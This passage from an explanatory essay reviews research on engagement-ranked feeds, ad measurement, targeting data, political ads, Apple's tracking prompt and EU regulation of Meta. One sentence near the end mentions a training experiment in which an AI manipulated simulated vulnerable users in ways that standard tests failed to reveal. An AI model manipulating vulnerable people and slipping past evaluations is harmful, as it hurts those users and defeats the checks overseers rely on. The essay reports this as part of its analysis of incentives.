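Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Opinions about a current event seem easier to shift in a few weeks than feelings about a party someone has supported for decades. A study of X's algorithm that measured only affective polarisation would have found no political effect.

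### Division without an engagement algorithm

Some of the effects blamed on ranking may also occur without it. For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a simple social network whose users were AI agents with political identities. The agents could post, repost and follow each other, and no algorithm learned what would engage each of them. The agents still split into partisan groups, a small elite attracted most of the attention, and the most partisan voices spread furthest.

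Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and an algorithm that favoured posts that appealed across party lines. These helped only modestly, and some eased one problem while making another worse. The likely cause was a loop in which emotional posts got more reposts, reposts brought new followers, and those followers spread the next emotional post.

Language models may follow partisan stereotypes more closely than people do, so the simulation is weak evidence about how much real division would remain without engagement ranking. It does show that a network can become divided without such ranking. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them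 to consume more extreme content.

### Is advertising the reason?

None of these experiments changed how a platform made money, so their evidence on ad funding is indirect. The strongest evidence is that people spend more time on Facebook when its algorithm ranks their feed. If everyone on Meta's apps had cut their use by a fifth, as participants with the chronological feed did, and ad load and prices had stayed the same, Meta's ad revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $13 billion lower. The real loss would probably be smaller, because those participants were unusually heavy users and ad prices tend to rise when there are fewer slots to sell. Even so, an ad-funded company has an obvious reason to rank by engagement.

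This gives platforms a reason to rank by engagement, but much less clearly a reason to promote hostility. Friendlier feeds reduced desktop use of Facebook by only seconds a day, and removing the points for angry reactions apparently didn't reduce activity. On X, friendlier feeds increased use. If that result holds up, X was showing people divisive posts that didn't help keep them on the site.

Factors other than revenue may shape a platform's politics. Gauthier's team notes that the effects of X's algorithm depend on its owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when their experiment began. But they also cite a study which found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content under different owners.

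Social networks, like chatbot companies, can want engagement even if they don't sell ads, so a better test would compare networks with different sources of revenue. Researchers could also track how one network's ranking weights changed as its ad income rose or fell. That would require access to the weights and to the company's reasons for changing them, which outsiders have mostly seen through leaks.

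## What happens when ads or targeting data are taken away

One way to judge how much ads and targeting data matter is to take them away and measure what changes. If targeting data is valuable, advertisers should win fewer customers without it. If ads harm people, those who don't see them should be better off. Researchers have tested both ideas on random groups of Facebook users. Apple and the European Union have also restricted targeting for whole populations. These restrictions show more than the experiments do about how companies adapt, but less about cause and effect.

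### Why advertisers struggle to measure ads

An advertiser can measure an ad's effect by withholding it from a random group of people and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 such experiments with large US retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on the ads was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser can't tell a campaign that lost half its money from one that made a 50% profit.

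Their earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), gives figures for a typical campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must add 35 cents of sales per person, which is 17.5 cents of gross profit. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because purchases are rare and fairly large. Suppose a million people can see the ads and another million can't:

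**standard error = $75 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10.6 cents**

If an experiment on two million people measures an effect of 35 cents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 56 cents. After the shop's costs, that is a return between −49% and +99%. The shop would know that the ads had some effect, but not whether they made money. With 200,000 people, the experiment would fail to detect any effect about three times out of four.

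Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms spent very different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if few of them knew what worked. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

Without a random group, the errors get much worse. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 of profit, so the ad breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. Now suppose 1.1% of the people who see it would have bought the product anyway, compared with 1.0% of those who don't. That small difference is one person in 1,000, six times the effect of the ad. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would think the ad was seven times as effective as it was. (The draft puts the bias at 600 times for people with a "10% higher" chance of buying, but this is only right if their chance is ten percentage points higher.)

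### Paid for sales that would have happened anyway

Facebook knows far more about its users than an advertiser does, so it might correct for such differences. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?* with 663 large Facebook experiments. They ignored the random control groups and tried to estimate each ad's effect by comparing people who had seen it with similar people who hadn't. They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. One method used machine learning to adjust for differences between the groups, and the other matched people with a similar chance of seeing the ad. The table shows the median increase that each approach attributed to the ads.

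| Outcome | Random experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A 5% increase means that the ad caused five of every 105 purchases by people who saw it. Machine-learning estimates would have put the number at about 20. Facebook is therefore partly selling its skill at finding people who were going to buy anyway, and even its own data wasn't enough to separate those sales from the ones its ads caused.

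Many advertisers use a simpler "last-click" rule, which credits a sale to an ad if the buyer recently clicked on it. This rule counts people who would have bought anyway and misses people who saw the ad, didn't click and bought later. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared the rule with the results of 2,226 Meta experiments. Last-click figures explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in extra sales per dollar. A model trained on other experiments to predict a campaign's effect from its characteristics explained 88%.

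The difference was smaller when judging only whether a campaign had cleared some threshold for success. The last-click rule led to a different conclusion from the experiment in 12–20% of campaigns, compared with 8–12% for the model. An advertiser relying on clicks would therefore usually make the right decision, even with a poor idea of how many sales its ads caused.

The model explained 37% of the variation when trained on 50 experiments and 81% when trained on 1,600, so only a very large advertiser or a platform could run enough experiments to build one. Amazon now uses a version of it, and Meta independently developed something similar. In *2026*, a January 2026 post about its AI, Meta reported that the latest version of its "incremental attribution" feature produced 24% more incremental conversions than its standard method. The feature was bringing in billions of dollars a year within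 seven months of its launch.

Better measurement of which sales ads cause could strengthen the incentive to persuade. A platform paid only for those sales can't profit just by predicting who is about to buy, so it has to change what people do, whether with honest ads or misleading ones.

### Taking purchase data away from advertisers

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured how much Meta's advertisers gain from off-site data, which records what people do on other companies' websites and apps. They ran two experiments on each of more than 70,000 live campaigns. In one, Meta's system used purchases on the advertiser's site to look for likely buyers, as usual. In the other, which covered a small part of the campaign, it looked for people likely to click on the ad. Meta can observe clicks without off-site data. In both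 experiments, the researchers withheld the ads from a random group so they could count the customers the ads had won.

The median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 with purchase data and $49.93 without it, an increase of 31%. At those costs, $1,000 of ads brought in about 26 extra customers with the data and 20 without it. About 90% of advertisers would have done worse without the data, and small advertisers lost much more than large ones.

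These numbers are hard to reconcile with Tim Hwang's view that online ads mostly don't work, because they include only customers who would not have bought without the ads. Whether the ads were worth the money depends on how much a business makes from each new customer. A shop that makes $45 would profit at the first price and lose money at the second, and one that makes $30 would lose money at either. The cost per extra customer also varied, from under $6 for the most effective tenth of campaigns to over $240 for the least effective.

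The result suggests that Meta has a strong incentive to keep collecting the data. If every advertiser on its apps had spent 24% less in the third quarter of 2026, matching the fall in customers per dollar, it would have lost about $15 billion of ad revenue. That is only a rough guide, because Wernerfelt and colleagues tested what happens when one advertiser loses the data and its rivals keep it. If every advertiser lost it, bids and ad prices would change too. Their test also covered only one of the ways platforms use off-site data.

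The ads still had roughly three-quarters of their effect. A platform with data only on what people do in its own apps can therefore sell effective ads.

The data may have helped mainly by matching people with products that suited them. Six months later, ads aimed at likely buyers had produced more long-term customers per dollar than ads aimed at likely clickers. If the data had mostly helped advertisers find people they could fool, fewer of those people should have kept buying. But Wernerfelt and colleagues point out that these customers might have seen more ads in the meantime, or kept buying what they had bought before. The study also didn't measure how much people value their privacy. Two of its four authors worked at Meta at the time, though the company had no right to block the results.

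### Facebook without ads

In 2013 Facebook began keeping ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how much ads bother people. In 2022 they offered each of 53,083 users in 13 countries a single, randomly chosen amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They then acted on the answers of a small random sample, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

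The median user without ads would have given up Facebook for $31.95 a month, and the median user with ads for $31.04. The 91-cent difference isn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from ads lowering Facebook's monthly value by $3.06 to raising it by $1.25. At the time, Facebook earned an average of $3.18 a month per user worldwide and about $16 in the United States and Canada. So the experiment can't rule out that ads lowered Facebook's value to the median user by almost as much as Facebook earned from the average user worldwide, but it does show that any loss is small compared with what people get from the service.

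Seeing ads reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9.4%, perhaps because the ads sent them to other sites or took the place of more absorbing posts. A platform that wants people to stay therefore has a reason to limit its ads or make them as absorbing as the posts around them.

The result is reassuring about how much ads annoy users, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ads manipulate them. Someone who buys a useless product because of a misleading ad may not blame Facebook, and may even be grateful for the tip. In the economic model with naive users, people overvalue the ads that mislead them, so asking them what Facebook is worth to them would miss the harm. Comparing people with and without ads would also miss higher product prices, because both groups pay them.

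Both groups also used a service that was built around advertising, with a feed designed to hold their attention. The experiment removed the ads and left the rest of the business in place. It didn't vary how Facebook targeted the ads, which is what most proposed privacy rules would change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Four of the seven researchers were Meta employees, and a fifth had been one during the research.

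### Six weeks without political ads

For six weeks before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the political ads in randomly chosen users' feeds with other ads. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, but half saw nine or fewer, and the most heavily targeted 1% saw at least 175.

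One group of Facebook users lost only the "list-targeted" ads, which campaigns aim at custom audiences, visitors to their websites, or people Facebook judges similar to a chosen group. These ads made up 62% of the political ads that people saw and, depending on the definition, 73% or 90% of those for the presidential campaigns.

Campaigns used this targeting mostly to reach their own side. Strong partisans saw the most presidential ads, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Nearly half of the presidential ads were for fundraising, and about a quarter were for persuasion. The campaigns seem to have spent more effort finding supporters who might donate than on what people commonly fear, which is finding wavering voters and exploiting their weaknesses.

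Removing all political ads, or only the list-targeted ones, had no detectable effect on how people felt about the candidates, whether they voted or how polarised they were. For affective polarisation, the experiment rules out an effect larger than 0.043 standard deviations, about as much as American polarisation has grown every two years since 1978. Removing list-targeted ads seemed to increase support for Donald Trump, but this was probably chance, because removing all political ads had no such effect and the increase wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

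The ads could still have been a good buy, because the presidential campaigns spent so little per person that a tiny effect would have repaid them. The researchers calculated that the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 30 net votes for a party, or up to $2,208 in donations, per extra $1,000 spent. An earlier estimate for television ads was about six votes per $1,000. The experiment therefore can't show whether Facebook ads were useless or five times as cost-effective as television. If they were five times as cost-effective, a campaign would want to buy them even though they would leave most people's opinions unchanged.

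The study covers only the last weeks of a bitter contest, when few people were likely to change their minds. Political ads might have more effect earlier in a campaign or in an election that gets less attention.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In 2021 Apple added a prompt to iPhones that lets people ask an app not to track them, which made it easier to refuse the kind of off-site tracking that Wernerfelt and colleagues studied. Apple still allows targeted ads, and Meta can still base them on what people do inside Facebook and Instagram.

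Investors expected serious damage. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the major ad platforms lost more than $140 billion in combined value after the change. Meta, at least, did better in the long run than investors feared. Its ad revenue reached $63 billion in a single quarter of 2026, though it might have grown even faster without the prompt.

The prompt also made ads harder to measure. When a person who has refused tracking sees an ad and buys the product, Meta may never learn of the sale. The ad then looks less effective than it was, and an advertiser might cut its budget for that reason alone. An estimate based on recorded sales would overstate how much the prompt reduced the ads' effectiveness.

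Limits on targeting data can protect people from being profiled, but they may also raise consumer prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which a fall in the effectiveness of digital ads led to more concentrated US markets and higher prices. This fits the finding that small advertisers depend most on off-site data. If a new shoe company can no longer find customers at a price it can afford, established ones face less competition and can charge more.

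### Meta's choices for Europeans

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users a real choice about the use of their data for advertising. In November 2023 Meta offered Europeans a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without ads, or the free version if they consented to personalised ads.

In April 2025 the European Commission ruled that this broke the law because it lacked a free option that used less personal data. It fined Meta €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the ruling covered March to November 2024 because Meta had by then added a free option with less personalised ads. The fine was less than half a day of Meta's revenue at the time.

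BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, says Meta put the new option late in a series of screens, described it in unclear and non-neutral language, and gave users the impression that they could ignore the later steps. If BEUC is right, Meta responded to a rule about targeting by steering users towards agreeing to be targeted.

Meta has a financial reason to care about that screen. It earned $5.12 a month per European Facebook user in early 2022. If less personalised ads brought in 24% less, each person who agreed to full personalisation would bring in about $15 more a year, or about $1.5 billion for 100 million people. Even a fraction of that sum would pay for a lot of work on the wording of a button. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because Meta's option doesn't remove the same data as the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues did.

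In December 2025, after Meta made minor changes, the Commission acknowledged Meta's promise to give users an "effective choice" between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited ones (European Commission, 2025). Meta was to present the options in January 2026. It also kept its paid ad-free version, according to heise online's *DMA*.

Meta had warned investors that further changes to the less personalised option could significantly reduce its European revenue (Meta (2025)). Its worldwide revenue then rose 28% in the second quarter of 2026, after the new choice was due to begin (Meta). Any loss in Europe was therefore too small to stop the company growing quickly, but the worldwide figure doesn't show whether European revenue fell.

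### Rules aimed at particular ads and harms

The EU also limits ads based on profiling minors or on sensitive data. A rule against profiling minors should protect them better than one that only removes targeting options, since it also covers the ad system's own predictions. Such a rule still depends on the platform knowing who is a minor.

Meta and Google withdrew from political advertising in the EU in response to its regulation on political ads, which has applied since October 2025. They had little revenue to lose. Even in the United States, where campaigns spend heavily, digital political ads on all platforms came to $1.6 billion in 2020, an amount Meta now earns from ads in less than three days. So ad revenue gives the big platforms only a weak reason to build AI that persuades voters, even if it gives them a strong reason to build AI that sells products. Specialist firms that depend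 on political clients have different incentives.

The American experiment suggests that the withdrawal probably had little effect on the average voter's opinions, and ordinary political posts remain in the feed. The withdrawal may matter more to parties that used the ads to raise money or to reach people who don't watch the news.

The EU's AI Act restricts harmful manipulation directly, whereas rules about data can leave a company free to manipulate people with whatever data it still holds. But a regulator has to prove the manipulation, and standard tests failed to reveal it in the training experiment with simulated vulnerable users.

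Scam ads are easier to identify. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive ads were shown billions of times in the EU, and some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities and make scams easier to report, among other changes. Meta can still contest the findings.

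The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $15.5 billion at Meta's current rate of revenue. A fine near that size would equal roughly two years of the income that Meta's staff attributed to "higher risk" scam ads, so it could change the company's calculations in a way that €200 million could not. An actual fine may be far smaller, and it would come years after the ads.

In July 2026, the Commission also preliminarily found that the design of Instagram and Facebook encourages addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. This finding concerns how much time each user spends on the platforms, which limits on targeting data don't address. Meta has faced similar pressure in US courts.

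### Persuading less or inferring more?

Meta's own reports suggest that it has got more use out of the data it kept. In late 2025 its ad-ranking model, GEM, began learning from longer records of each person's behaviour and from more data on how people respond to ordinary Instagram posts. Neither kind of data requires reports from shops' websites. Another new model, which helps choose Instagram ads as people scroll, raised conversion rates by 3% in the same quarter.

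Meta has found more uses for the off-site data it still receives. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta now also uses information from advertisers to help choose posts and shape its AI's answers. Meta is removing a setting that let people disconnect this data, though another setting lets them keep it out of their feeds and AI answers.

Apple's and the EU's restrictions don't explain all of this improvement. Meta would have wanted better predictions anyway, and the same advances in AI made them possible for companies that faced no new limits. The timing shows only that restrictions on data didn't stop ad systems from improving. There is no comparable evidence that Meta's ads became less persuasive or manipulative, because Meta mostly reports clicks and conversions.

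Limits on outside data also make it more valuable for a platform to have the whole sale happen in its own apps, where it can observe each step. Meta's US revenue from ads that open a chat with a business grew by more than 50% in late 2025. In Mexico and the Philippines, Meta's AI was already holding over a million conversations a week on behalf of businesses. Meta plans to let these assistants complete tasks for customers inside WhatsApp, as well as answer questions about stock. If people also buy there, Meta could learn which sales pitches work, without tracking anyone across other companies' sites. In the persuasion experiments, holding a conversation increased an AI's influence several times as much as using personal data did.
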